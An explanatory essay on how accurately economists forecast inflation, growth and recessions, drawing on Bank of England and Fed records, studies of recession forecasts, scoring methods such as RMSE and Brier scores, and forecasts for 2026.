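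Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, though it may seem more impressive than a run of ordinary successes. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence seldom predicts one. People who overreact to signals predict them more often, so they are also more likely to be right when one happens, as Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*.

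An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose inflation averages 2 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Each forecaster sees a signal equal to next year's inflation plus random noise, which also has a standard deviation of 1 point. A careful forecaster moves only halfway from 2 percent towards the signal, which is the best forecast because half of the signal's variance is noise. An excitable one uses the signal itself as the forecast.

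| | Careful forecaster | Excitable forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE over many years | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Chance of forecasting at least 4.5 percent when inflation reaches 5 percent | 2 percent | 69 percent |

The excitable forecaster is clearly worse overall but is about 30 times as likely to be credited with predicting the surge.

Denrell and Fang found a similar pattern in lab experiments and in forecasts of interest rates and inflation from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. In the interview *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) says that the analyst with the largest number of correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall record. This analyst's forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a Californian clothing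 company that could not make its $250 jeans fast enough. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

The survey evidence is thin because it covers only three years, from mid-2002 to mid-2005, as the investors' blog Daily Speculations objects. The United States had no recession then, so the survey cannot show whether people who correctly warn of a crisis are poor forecasters. Denrell also goes too far in saying that successful bold predictions tell us nothing about competence. Someone who made three bold predictions in a career and got all of them right would deserve attention. It is more useful to ask what share of a forecaster's bold predictions came true. Roger Babson's earlier false alarms therefore count against his correct warning of the 1929 crash, and the same check applies to those credited with foreseeing the 2008 crisis.

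### Vague outlooks and forgotten misses

Judging a forecasting record fairly requires a complete list of the person's predictions, which rarely exists. *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts* (Mouynes, 2026) gives the example of Jiang Xueqin, a lecturer who became famous online for predicting the war between the United States and Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Jiang has made hundreds of predictions, and according to Mouynes, most are unresolved or wrong.

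Mouynes also graded 135 year-ahead outlooks published over a decade by fifteen institutions, including banks such as Goldman Sachs, the consultancy Teneo and the IMF. She is a former foreign minister of Panama who now runs a geopolitical advisory firm. She used a public scoring guide, and a second researcher independently graded every outlook. About 22 outlooks, or 16 percent, named the event that went on to move markets. Three calls explained how the event would affect an investor's portfolio. Mouynes mainly complains that the outlooks mostly offered themes, such as "AI is a risk", without odds or deadlines.

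Her complaint about vagueness is fair, but the 16 percent is hard to interpret. Using a second person to grade the outlooks makes the scores more reliable but doesn't make the test fairer. Nobody could reasonably have named the pandemic in an outlook written in December 2019, and a forecaster can give sensible odds on growth and inflation without identifying the year's biggest surprise. If false alarms aren't penalized, an outlook that lists fifty risks also has a better chance of naming the right event than one that lists five. A fair test would compare the outlooks with a benchmark, such as a list of the risks most often mentioned in that month's newspapers. If each year had one main event, the 135 grades also depend on only about ten events.

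Mouynes adds that banks' year-end targets for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, did worse than a coin flip. She cites 2022, when banks expected gains and shares fell by 19 percent, and 2023, when banks were too pessimistic and shares rose by 24 percent. Two years are too few to establish this, and a coin flip can only predict whether the index will rise or fall, while a target gives a level. *Nobody Knows Anything* (Kunimoto, 2026) has a fuller record for one bank, comparing all of Goldman Sachs's original targets since 2015 with the index. The target was too low in 8 of 11 years and came within 3 percent only once.

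More people are now trying to keep complete records. The intelligence firm Stratfor assesses its own forecasts each year, most recently in *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026), though it has an incentive to grade itself generously. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok 2026) describes a public database that uses AI to find and score tens of thousands of predictions by well-known people. It ranks them by the Wilson score, which rewards both accuracy and the number of predictions. In the usual version, the score is the bottom of the 95 percent confidence range for a person's true success rate. Someone with 9 correct predictions out of 10 scores 60 percent, while someone with 80 out of 100 scores 71 percent and ranks higher.

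The economist Tabarrok was surprised to rank first. He warns that some of the statements the AI marked as predictions seemed to be about current events. The Wilson score also doesn't account for how hard a prediction is, so a person could move up the ranking by predicting many things that everyone already expects.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike the prediction of an eclipse, an economic forecast can prompt reactions that make it wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that, under fairly mild conditions, a public forecast can still come true when people react to it.

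Suppose the price of wheat will be 300 minus half the price that farmers expect, because farmers plant more when they expect a high price. If farmers expect 240, the price will be 180, and an economist who privately forecasts 180 will be right. But if the economist publishes that forecast and farmers believe it, they will plant less and the price will be 210. A published forecast of 200 will be right if farmers believe it, because 300 − 100 = 200.

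Grunberg and Modigliani showed that such a self-consistent forecast always exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. A curve plotting the outcome against the forecast must then meet the line where the two are equal. The proof does not show how to find that forecast. To do so, the economist has to know how people will react to it, which may be harder than forecasting the price.

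A correct forecast can be impossible when the response to it changes suddenly. If a government prevents a crisis whenever economists predict one, and otherwise does nothing and the crisis happens, then both "there will be a crisis" and "there will be no crisis" are wrong. Forecasting a probability can sometimes solve this. Suppose the chance of a crisis is 60 percent without a warning, and falls by half a percentage point for every percentage point of probability that economists announce, because ministers take more precautions. If economists announce 40 percent, the chance falls by 20 points to 40 percent, and the forecast is correct.

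In other cases, more than one forecast can come true. If a respected economist predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, even though the bank would have survived if the forecast had been reassuring. Central banks deliberately use a milder version of this effect. Coroneo cites research suggesting that a central bank can influence market expectations by publishing its interest rate projections, which may make it easier to stabilise the economy. When inflation then returns to target as forecast, this is partly due to the bank's influence.

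Warnings that prompt a successful response are the hardest to score. The Bank of England's recession forecast of August 2022 assumed no new help with energy bills, and the following month the government capped household energy prices. Counting the forecast as a plain miss would be unfair, because its condition did not hold. But the Bank should not get credit for preventing a recession either, since most people had expected the government to help anyway. Bernanke recommends publishing alternative scenarios alongside the main forecast. If one forecast assumed government help and another assumed none, evaluators could at least score the one whose assumption held. The other would remain untested, a problem that affects all predictions about policy.

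### When some errors cost more than others

A biased forecast can be the best one for its user. Suppose a finance ministry thinks tax revenue is equally likely to be 90, 95, 100, 105 or 110 billion. If revenue falls short of the forecast, the ministry has to make emergency cuts, which do 3 units of harm per billion. If revenue exceeds the forecast, the ministry has postponed some useful spending, which does 1 unit of harm per billion.

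| Forecast (billions) | Average harm |
|---|---|
| 90 | 10 |
| 95 | 9 |
| 100 | 12 |

The ministry should forecast revenue of 95 billion, even though revenue will average 100 billion. Its forecasts will fail a standard test for bias because they will be 5 billion too low on average, but correcting them would do more harm than good.

Bias can also come from the type of forecast. Bernanke explains that the Bank of England's main forecasts give the most likely outcome, not the average of all possible outcomes. If inflation has a 60 percent chance of being 2 percent and a 40 percent chance of being 4 percent, the most likely outcome is 2 percent but the average is 2.8 percent. A forecaster who always predicts 2 percent in this situation will be 0.8 percentage points too low on average.

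These explanations are easy to abuse, because someone can excuse almost any bias after the fact by claiming that the opposite error would have been worse. Forecasters should therefore say beforehand which errors they are trying to avoid, or publish a neutral forecast and let users add their own safety margin. Any deliberate bias should also protect the user rather than the forecaster. A television pundit may exaggerate because one spectacular success helps them more than ten forgotten failures hurt them, but this does not make the forecasts useful to viewers.

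### What a scorable record contains

In its *Forecast register* (2026), the small advisory firm Vigil Consilium tries to make its predictions easy to check. The register contains 53 judgements about 2027, whose wording the firm froze in November 2026. Each has a rule, written in advance, that specifies what evidence would support or contradict it. If that evidence does not appear within 90 days of the deadline, the firm will mark the judgement as unresolved. It is too early to know how accurate the judgements are, or how strictly the firm will apply its own rules.

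Economists could put most of what they tell the public in a form that can be scored. "Britain faces a serious risk of recession" is impossible to score. A scorable version would be "There is a 25 percent chance that British GDP will fall in two consecutive quarters of 2027, according to the statistics office's first estimates, if the government keeps to its announced tax plans." The economist would also have to say what happens to the forecast if the tax plans change, and name a benchmark, such as how often recessions have happened. They would then need to publish many such forecasts about different events and leave the failures in the record.

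## How accurate are forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment?

Professional forecasts of inflation and growth a year ahead typically miss by half a percentage point to a point in calm years, and can miss by several points in turbulent ones. Forecasters usually do better than simple rules up to a year ahead, but have little or no advantage beyond that. Some of the best recent evidence comes from the Bank of England, which evaluates its own forecasts in detail and publishes the data and code so outsiders can check the results.

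### The Bank of England's record

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) covers forecasts made between February 2015 and August 2025. It compares the Bank's forecasts with those of rival models, which use only the information available when the Bank made each forecast. Where possible, the Bank's staff checked all the forecasts against the data as they stood three years after first publication.

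The table gives the Bank's RMSE in percentage points. Inflation, growth and wage growth are changes over four quarters, so "current quarter" means the year ending in the quarter when the Bank published the forecast.

| | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 2015–19 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Inflation, 2022–25 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| GDP growth, 2015–19 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
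| GDP growth, 2022–25 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Wage growth, 2015–19 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Wage growth, 2022–25 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Unemployment rate, 2015–19 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Unemployment rate, 2022–25 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The typical error in year-ahead inflation forecasts was about six times as large in 2022–25 as in 2015–19. The table leaves out 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic made growth almost impossible to forecast. Including those years raises the root mean square error (RMSE) of year-ahead growth forecasts to 5.1 percentage points for the whole decade.

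Unemployment forecasts kept their accuracy much better, and those for three years ahead became more accurate. Between 2015 and 2019, the Bank's three-year forecasts had been a full percentage point too high on average, and this bias accounts for most of their RMSE of 1.1.

The Bank's large errors for growth in the current quarter are mainly due to later revisions of the data. Its forecasts made since August 2021 were fairly close to the first published figures, with an RMSE of 0.5 percentage points, but the RMSE against the revised figures is 1.4 points.

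The Bank also tested whether its forecasts were efficient by looking for patterns in the errors. Inflation forecasts failed only one of eight tests, while unemployment forecasts failed seven. However, the inflation errors were much larger, and a few enormous errors can hide a pattern that would be easy to see in a less volatile series. Passing most of the tests is therefore weak evidence that the Bank forecast inflation well.

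### How much better than a simple rule?

The next table gives relative RMSEs for 2015–25, with values above 1 favouring the Bank.

| Benchmark | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression, inflation | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Autoregression, GDP growth | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Autoregression, wage growth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Autoregression, unemployment | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
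| COMPASS model, inflation | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of outside forecasters, inflation | not available | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The Bank's biggest advantage over an autoregression is in describing the present. Its staff follow monthly prices and business surveys, and in 2020 they knew that the government had closed the shops, whereas an autoregression uses none of this information. The Bank's forecasts of inflation and growth are still moderately better a year ahead, but no better two years ahead.

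The autoregression's unemployment forecasts were more accurate than the Bank's up to a year ahead. Much of the gap is due to the Bank's assumptions about when the furlough scheme would end. The Bank's current-quarter RMSE for unemployment was 0.8 over the whole decade but only 0.2 in both 2015–19 and 2022–25, so the pandemic must account for most of that error. However, the Bank acknowledges that its unemployment errors were also relatively large at other times.

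COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, seems to have predicted inflation slightly better on its own than the Bank did with the help of other models and human judgement. This comparison is unfair to the Bank's past forecasters because it uses a version of COMPASS that was not available in 2021. The staff re-estimated the model using only the data available at each date, but the Bank adopted this version, with an improved treatment of energy, in February 2025. Its designers already knew that an energy crisis had caused the largest inflation error in decades.

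The Bank may choose flattering tests when it grades its own forecasts, but an outsider, Coroneo, reached similar conclusions. She compared the Bank's inflation forecasts for 2014 to 2023 with an autoregression and a no-change rule. In the second half of that period, the Bank's mean absolute error a year ahead was 2.4 percentage points, against 2.8 for the autoregression and 3.1 for no change. Half of the Bank's errors at that horizon were smaller than 1.2 points, so a few large misses raised the average. Two years ahead, the Bank and the autoregression were almost equally accurate.

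Those misses also make it hard to say whether the Bank's advantage was more than luck. Coroneo applied the Diebold–Mariano test to each half of the period, only 20 quarters each. In the second half, the Bank's forecasts up to a year ahead were significantly better than the autoregression's when she used absolute errors, but the result depended on the choice of error measure.

### Other forecasters made the same errors

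Outside forecasters predicted the surge in inflation no better than the Bank of England did. Bernanke compared the Bank's forecasts with the consensus forecast collected by the firm Consensus Economics. Their errors in predicting British inflation a year ahead had a correlation of 0.97. From the second quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023, the Bank's root mean squared error was 4.60 points and the consensus's was 4.67.

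Other central banks had similar trouble in their own countries. The table gives their RMSEs for inflation one year ahead.

| Central bank | 2015–19 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway's Norges Bank | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden's Riksbank | 0.38 | 5.01 |

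Sweden's central bank was the most accurate in the calm years and the least accurate in the turbulent ones, while Norway's went from last to second. These rankings provide little evidence that some central banks are reliably better at forecasting than others. The comparison is also rough, because some countries faced more difficult conditions than others. The jump in natural gas prices, for example, hit Britain and the euro area harder than North America.

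Growth forecasts were less alike. In one quarter of 2021, the Bank overestimated British growth by around 10 percentage points and the consensus underestimated it by about as much, because they had made opposite guesses about how quickly the economy would recover from the pandemic. Their RMSEs for the period were still close, so forecasters with similar RMSEs may have held very different views of the economy.

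The shared errors are a good defence against the charge that the Bank of England was unusually incompetent, but a weaker defence of economists in general. Forecasters may all miss an event because nobody could have foreseen it, or because they share a mistaken theory or copy one another's assumptions. Coroneo points out that the Bank and the outside forecasters may both have relied on the interest rates that markets expected. One has to examine what caused the errors to tell whether the forecasters were unlucky or their economics was wrong.

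### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4 percent at the end of the year and return to the Bank's 2 percent target by the end of 2023. Inflation instead reached 10.8 percent in the fourth quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter.

When the Bank of England re-ran the forecast with actual energy prices, predicted inflation rose by about 4 percentage points, which accounts for roughly half of the error. The Bank had assumed that gas prices would follow the path implied by financial markets, but by the third quarter of 2022 that path was 77 percent below the actual price. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was an important cause of the rise in gas prices, although they had already risen steeply before it.

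The prices of Britain's other imported goods also rose unexpectedly, because the pandemic had disrupted supply chains and demand was strong. Under the Bank's usual assumptions, this added nearly 1 point to the error. The staff estimate that it added about 2 points more, because firms passed on their higher costs faster and more fully than usual.

The Bank's models assumed the wrong response to higher import prices, so knowing those prices in advance would not have been enough to avoid the extra 2 points of error. That figure is also uncertain, because the staff estimated it afterwards from how goods prices had moved. The energy calculation benefits from hindsight too, since it uses the redesigned COMPASS model. More than half of the peak error seems to have come from events the Bank could not have been expected to predict, and at least a quarter from misjudging how the economy would respond.

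In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets British interest rates, defends the Bank of England by stressing that its forecasts are conditional. He argues that the Bank would have predicted much of the inflation of 2022 to 2024 if it had known the later path of energy prices and other global factors. He compares blaming it for not knowing them to marking students' homework with the wrong answer key.

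This defence is fairly convincing for the peak in inflation but much less so for what followed. Two-year-ahead forecasts made since August 2021 were on average nearly 2 percentage points too low for inflation and nearly 3 points too low for wage growth. Changes in energy prices cannot explain this, because wholesale energy prices fell faster than the Bank had assumed in its forecasts from November 2021 to August 2022, which should have made inflation lower than forecast. Other changes in the Bank's assumptions explain little of the error.

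The Bank's main explanation is that workers sought higher pay to restore their living standards after prices jumped, and firms then raised prices again to cover the wage bill. One model's estimate is that this added nearly 1 percentage point to British inflation in late 2023. The Bank's forecasts may also have underestimated how much higher wages raise inflation two to three years later. Research by its staff found that they did, but such results are sensitive to the years included, and so far only five three-year forecasts from this period can be evaluated. Still, this part of the forecast error looks more like a failure of economics than the error at inflation's peak does.

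### "Transitory" inflation in the United States

American policymakers made a similar mistake. From April 2021, the Federal Reserve's official statements attributed the rise in inflation largely to "transitory" factors. That June, its policymakers' median projection for inflation was 3.4 percent in 2021 and 2.1 percent in 2022, as measured by the consumer spending price index (PCE) that the Fed targets. Inflation exceeded 5 percent in both years. The Fed stopped describing inflation as transitory in late 2021 and began raising interest rates in March 2022.

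"Transitory" was a poor forecast partly because it was vague. Many people took it to mean that inflation would soon fall. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman at the time, later said the Fed had meant that the shock would not leave inflation permanently higher. That judgement was not entirely wrong, since PCE inflation fell below 3 percent by the end of 2023 without mass unemployment. But the June projections gave figures for specific years, and the one for 2022 was more than 3 points too low.

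A few prominent economists had warned of inflation. In February 2021 Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, argued that the government's planned stimulus was so large it could cause inflation of a kind not seen in a generation. The next month he put the chance of persistently higher inflation with weak growth at about one in three. He deserves credit for taking the risk seriously when most forecasters did not, but he did not call it the most likely outcome.

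He was also only partly right about the cause. Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard, who had himself worried about the stimulus, later estimated that most of the initial surge in inflation came from energy, food and shortages of particular goods. An overheated labour market, the main concern of the stimulus's critics, contributed little at first but became more important later.

### The Federal Reserve's projections

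Each quarter, the Fed publishes anonymous projections by its individual policymakers. The press usually reports the median, which is not the committee's official view. Bernanke explains that the Fed's staff also prepare a forecast for each policy meeting, but the public cannot see it for about five years.

Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, point out that the Fed's median inflation projections for two and three years ahead are almost always very close to its 2 percent target. They conclude that these projections reflect where policymakers want inflation to go and give very little information about where it is likely to be. At worst, they argue, presenting a goal as a forecast hides how uncertain inflation is.

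The usual reply is that the Fed asks each policymaker to assume "appropriate monetary policy", meaning the interest rates they think would best achieve the Fed's goals. Someone who believes interest rates can control inflation within three years will naturally project 2 percent inflation. On this view, the interesting information is the interest rates and unemployment that the policymaker thinks will be necessary to get there.

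The reply explains why the projections look as they do, but it also means that nobody should use them as ordinary forecasts. It is a weaker excuse for errors than an unexpected war would be, because the policymakers jointly choose the interest rates they make assumptions about. If inflation stays above 2 percent for years, either policy was not what they considered appropriate, or it worked less well than they expected, or new shocks kept arriving. Warsh acknowledged in September that inflation had been above target for more than five years (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026).

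Steil also argues that Fed policymakers' inflation projections are systematically less accurate than private forecasts. Older research found that the Fed had an advantage in forecasting inflation, and later work cited by Coroneo attributes that advantage to the Fed's better knowledge of its own intentions. Both can be true if the findings concern different periods, or if Fed staff forecasts are more accurate than the policymakers' projections.

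### Has accuracy improved over the decades?

Forecast errors can shrink because forecasters improve or because the economy becomes calmer. James Stock and Mark Watson distinguished between the two in a 2007 study of American inflation. Inflation became easier to predict after the mid-1980s, so forecasts, including those from simple rules, had much smaller errors than in the 1970s, and sophisticated models lost much of their advantage over the simple rules.

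The Bank of England's recent record shows the same effect in reverse. Its forecast errors became far larger after 2020, but the autoregression's did too, so the comparison gives no reason to think that the Bank's forecasters became less skilled.

The record also shows little sign that the Bank learned from its errors. An evaluation in 2015 found that its forecasts tended to overestimate unemployment, and the Bank continued to do so at every horizon over the next ten years. Its forecasts in the early 2010s were well known for overestimating wage growth. They continued to do so until the pandemic, then began to underestimate it by a much larger margin.

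Celasun and colleagues evaluated the IMF's growth forecasts for 2004 to 2017. They found that the short-term forecasts had little bias and were about as accurate as the consensus, but that those for two to five years ahead tended to be too high. In up to half of the countries, the longer-term forecasts were less accurate than assuming that growth would match its recent average.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares economic and budget forecasts for the American Congress. Its latest evaluation, *CBO's Economic Forecasting Record* (2025), compares its forecasts from as early as 1976 with those of the White House, the SPF and the Blue Chip consensus, another survey of private forecasters. Earlier editions found that CBO and the other forecasters were similarly accurate and tended to make their largest errors at the same times, such as around turning points in the business cycle or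 when productivity growth changed.

Forecasters have probably improved most at estimating the current state of the economy, because they now have far more timely data. This is useful, but a more modest achievement than forecasting two years ahead.

### How have forecasts for 2026 fared?

Most forecasts for 2026 underestimated inflation, and many of those made during the year also underestimated growth. The main shock was the war with Iran, which began early in the year and drove up energy prices. The table compares some forecasts with the latest figures, some of which are still estimates. All numbers are percentages.

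| Forecast | Date of forecast | Forecast | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US PCE inflation at the end of 2026, median of Fed policymakers | December 2023 | 2.0 | 3.6 (August) |
| The same | December 2025 | 2.4 | 3.6 (August) |
| US growth in 2026, CBO | January 2026 | 2.2 | 2.4 (first half), above 3 (third quarter) |
| British inflation in April 2026, Bank of England | February 2026 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
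| World growth in 2026, OECD | September 2026 | 2.9 | 3.2 (December projection) |

The British error is the easiest to explain. Taylor reports that energy accounts for almost all of the difference between the Bank's forecast of 2 percent and the actual figure of 2.8 percent, so the forecast would have been nearly right without the war.

The Bank's forecasts had been going wrong even before that. Between February 2025 and February 2026, it repeatedly lowered its inflation forecast and raised its unemployment forecast. Taylor partly blames the assumption that interest rates would follow the path implied by markets. That path includes a premium for risk, so it was higher than the rates investors actually expected. Rates that high would have pushed inflation below target, and the Bank could forecast a return to 2 percent only by assuming a recovery in spending that never came.

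In April 2026 the Bank dropped its single main forecast, as it had once before, at the start of the pandemic. It instead published three scenarios with different energy prices and different effects on wages, and did not present any of them as its best guess. This was a candid response to uncertainty, but it made the Bank's expectations harder to check against outcomes.

CBO (2026) forecast that U.S. growth would rise to 2.2 percent because of tax changes and the end of a government shutdown. That forecast now looks slightly too low. In October Warsh reported that statisticians had revised first-half growth up from 1.8 to 2.4 percent, and that third-quarter growth was probably above 3 percent.

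The White House's economists were much too optimistic about growth. They projected about 4 percent a year from 2025 to 2028, according to the *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* (2026) from CRFB, a group that campaigns for lower deficits. Growth was around 2.5 percent in the 2025 fiscal year and 2.2 percent in the 2026 one. CRFB rightly cautions that many policies have changed since the projections, so the gap does not by itself prove that the economists misjudged the tax law's effects. But 4 percent would have been an extraordinary pace for the American economy, and CBO's more ordinary forecast has come much closer.

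Growth elsewhere was also stronger than forecasters had expected. Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, raised its forecast by 0.3 points in less than three months. The OECD credits government support, alternative energy supplies, firms' ability to adapt and a boom in AI investment. The Brussels Times' *EU growth defies expectations, but inflation, deficits loom over economic outlook* (2026) reports that in November the European Commission raised its forecasts for the European Union to 1.4 percent for growth and 3.3 percent for inflation.

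In 2026, forecasters may again have overestimated how much expensive energy reduces growth. After the energy crisis of 2022, the Bank of England concluded that it had made this mistake because households and firms had become better at using less energy. Two episodes are not enough to establish a rule, and the AI boom would have raised growth this time anyway. The gloomiest predictions have failed so far. Brooks (2026) notes in *Lessons from 2026* that oil never reached the $200 a barrel that some people predicted early in the war.

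It is still unclear whether inflation will persist as it did after 2022. In June, Fed policymakers again projected that it would slow sharply the following year (The Business Times, *Kevin Warsh kicks off US Fed chief tenure with sweeping review*, 2026). American consumer price inflation for September then exceeded the consensus forecast (Chinn, *Inflation Upside Surprise*, 2026). By late October, hundreds of economists surveyed by Reuters expected high inflation to last well into 2027 and were increasingly worried that it would spread beyond energy (AsiaOne, *High inflation to persist globally into next year, Reuters poll shows*, 2026). Taylor is less worried about Britain, where rising unemployment and slower wage growth have left workers less able to demand large pay rises than they were in 2022.

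## Can economists predict recessions?

Economists rarely foresee a recession before the year it happens. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts of annual GDP growth with actual growth in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They counted any calendar year in which GDP fell as a recession, which gave 153 recession years out of 1,306, or 12 percent. In April of the year before, the consensus forecast was for GDP to fall in only 5 of the 153. By October of the recession year, the number had risen to 118.

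| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen, consensus | False alarms, consensus | Mean error in recessions, consensus | Recessions foreseen, IMF | False alarms, IMF | Mean error in recessions, IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 5 | 8 | −5.85 | 6 | 14 | −5.85 |
| October, year before | 14 | 18 | −4.82 | 17 | 11 | −5.15 |
| April, same year | 84 | 27 | −2.01 | 81 | 24 | −1.94 |
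| October, same year | 118 | 33 | −0.41 | 113 | 27 | −0.52 |

In April of the year before a recession, forecasters on average expected growth of about 3 percent, much as they would for any other year. They usually sensed trouble around the middle of that year and began to lower their forecasts, but by far too little. The early errors were larger for emerging economies (a mean of 7.35 percentage points for the consensus forecast) than for advanced ones (4.68 points).

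Argentina's GDP fell every year from 1999 to 2002, but in April of the year before each fall, the consensus forecast was for growth. For 2001, forecasters first predicted growth of about 4 percent, then lowered their forecasts over two years until they matched the actual fall of about 4 percent.

The IMF's record is almost the same as that of the private-sector consensus, and the correlation between their errors across all years is above 0.9. This counts against the theory that private forecasters miss recessions because their clients dislike bad news, since the IMF has different incentives.

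Forty of the 153 recession years were in 2009, so the study covers far fewer than 153 separate events. But its main result doesn't depend on the global financial crisis. The consensus forecasts made each April for the following year missed all 70 recession years before 2008.

*Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* (Loungani and Trehan, 2002) reports a similar failure in an earlier, overlapping sample, where the consensus forecast from the previous April missed 70 of 72 recessions. Recoveries were much easier to predict. In 26 industrial countries, April forecasts for the year of a recovery averaged 2.1 percent growth, and actual growth was 2 percent. This is weak evidence of insight, because forecasters mostly assumed that a recession would end within a year, and most did. When the British recession of 1991 continued into 1992, the same assumption made their forecasts badly wrong.

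### Why overall accuracy is a poor test

The April forecasts for the following year look respectable if one simply counts how many were right.

| | GDP grew | GDP fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus forecast growth | 1,145 | 148 | 1,293 |
| Consensus forecast a fall | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 1,153 | 153 | 1,306 |

Across the 63 economies, the consensus was right about the direction of GDP in 1,150 cases, or 88.1 percent. A forecaster who never predicted a recession would have been right in 1,153 cases, or 88.3 percent. The consensus did slightly worse because it correctly predicted five recessions but also predicted eight that didn't happen.

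Because recessions are rare, overall accuracy mostly measures how well forecasters do in years without one. The hit rate, which covers only recession years, and the false alarm rate, which covers only the other years, are more informative. In April of the year before the one being forecast, the consensus had a hit rate of 3.3 percent (5 ÷ 153) and a false alarm rate of 0.7 percent (8 ÷ 1,153). By October of the forecast year, the rates were 77 percent and 2.9 percent. A forecaster who never predicts a recession scores zero on both at every date.

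The early forecasts did contain a little information. In April of the year before, the consensus almost never predicted a recession, but 5 of the 13 it did predict happened. That is 38 percent, about three times the usual frequency, so a consensus forecast of falling GDP was a serious warning.

Whether predicting five recessions is worth eight false alarms depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed recession does ten, never predicting a recession would miss all 153 and do 153 × 10 = 1,530 units of harm. The consensus forecast missed 148 and raised eight false alarms, which comes to 148 × 10 + 8 = 1,488 units, less than 3 percent lower.

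### Missed booms and slow revisions

Judging forecasters only on recession years is a little unfair. Even the best possible forecasts vary less than the economy does, so they are too high on average in the worst years and too low in the best ones. An efficient forecaster would also have a negative mean error in the table above, though probably a smaller one.

An and colleagues found the opposite error in 175 boom years, defined as years when a country's growth was more than one standard deviation above its average. Even in December of those years, growth forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. They take this as some evidence that forecasters lack information about unusual years, rather than being afraid to predict recessions. Selecting years for their high growth would produce part of this pattern anyway, which weakens the evidence. But an error of that size is harder to excuse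 in December, when forecasters already have data for most of the year.

Financial crises do not explain the failures either. When the researchers excluded recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the results barely changed.

They also applied Nordhaus's test of whether one revision predicts the next. For every point the consensus changed between October and the following April, it changed another 0.35 points in the same direction between April and October. For the IMF, the figure was 0.21. Forecasters could therefore have improved their forecasts by making their first revision larger.

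In recession years, the consensus figure fell from 0.35 to 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers conclude that forecasters were no longer slow to absorb news in those years, but the study's estimates are too imprecise to establish this. For advanced economies, the consensus results show no statistically significant difference between recession years and other years.

### What probabilities did forecasters give?

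A forecast of positive growth can hide a substantial risk of recession. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30 percent chance that GDP will fall by 2 percent and a 70 percent chance that it will grow by 2.5 percent. The average is growth of 1.15 percent, so if a recession follows, the forecast counts as a miss. Asking forecasters for probabilities reveals the recession risk that the average hides.

Since the Survey of Professional Forecasters began, its panel has estimated the probability that American GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Dimitriadis and colleagues evaluated the panel's average estimates for 195 quarters between 1971 and 2019. The panel was good at distinguishing quarters when GDP fell from those when it grew if it was forecasting the current quarter or the next, but had virtually no ability to do so four quarters ahead.

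They also calculated Brier scores for a smaller set of 61 quarters between 1972 and 2006. GDP fell in 23 percent of these quarters, and someone who forecast a 23 percent chance of a fall every time would have scored 0.177.

| Quarters ahead | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 0.045 | 0.104 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.19 |
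| 4 | 0.177 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 |

Each Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus 0.177, apart from rounding. Four quarters ahead, the panel's slight discrimination exactly offset its miscalibration, so its forecasts scored no better than a constant forecast of 23 percent. Forecaster 65, who answered more often than almost any other panellist, did worse than the average of the panel. Their skill score was 0.19 one quarter ahead but −0.17 two quarters ahead, where the constant forecast was better.

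The benchmark has an unfair advantage because it uses the share of quarters in which GDP fell, and nobody knew in 1972 that this would be 23 percent. The scores are also uncertain, because GDP fell in only about 14 of the 61 quarters, and those quarters came from a handful of recessions.

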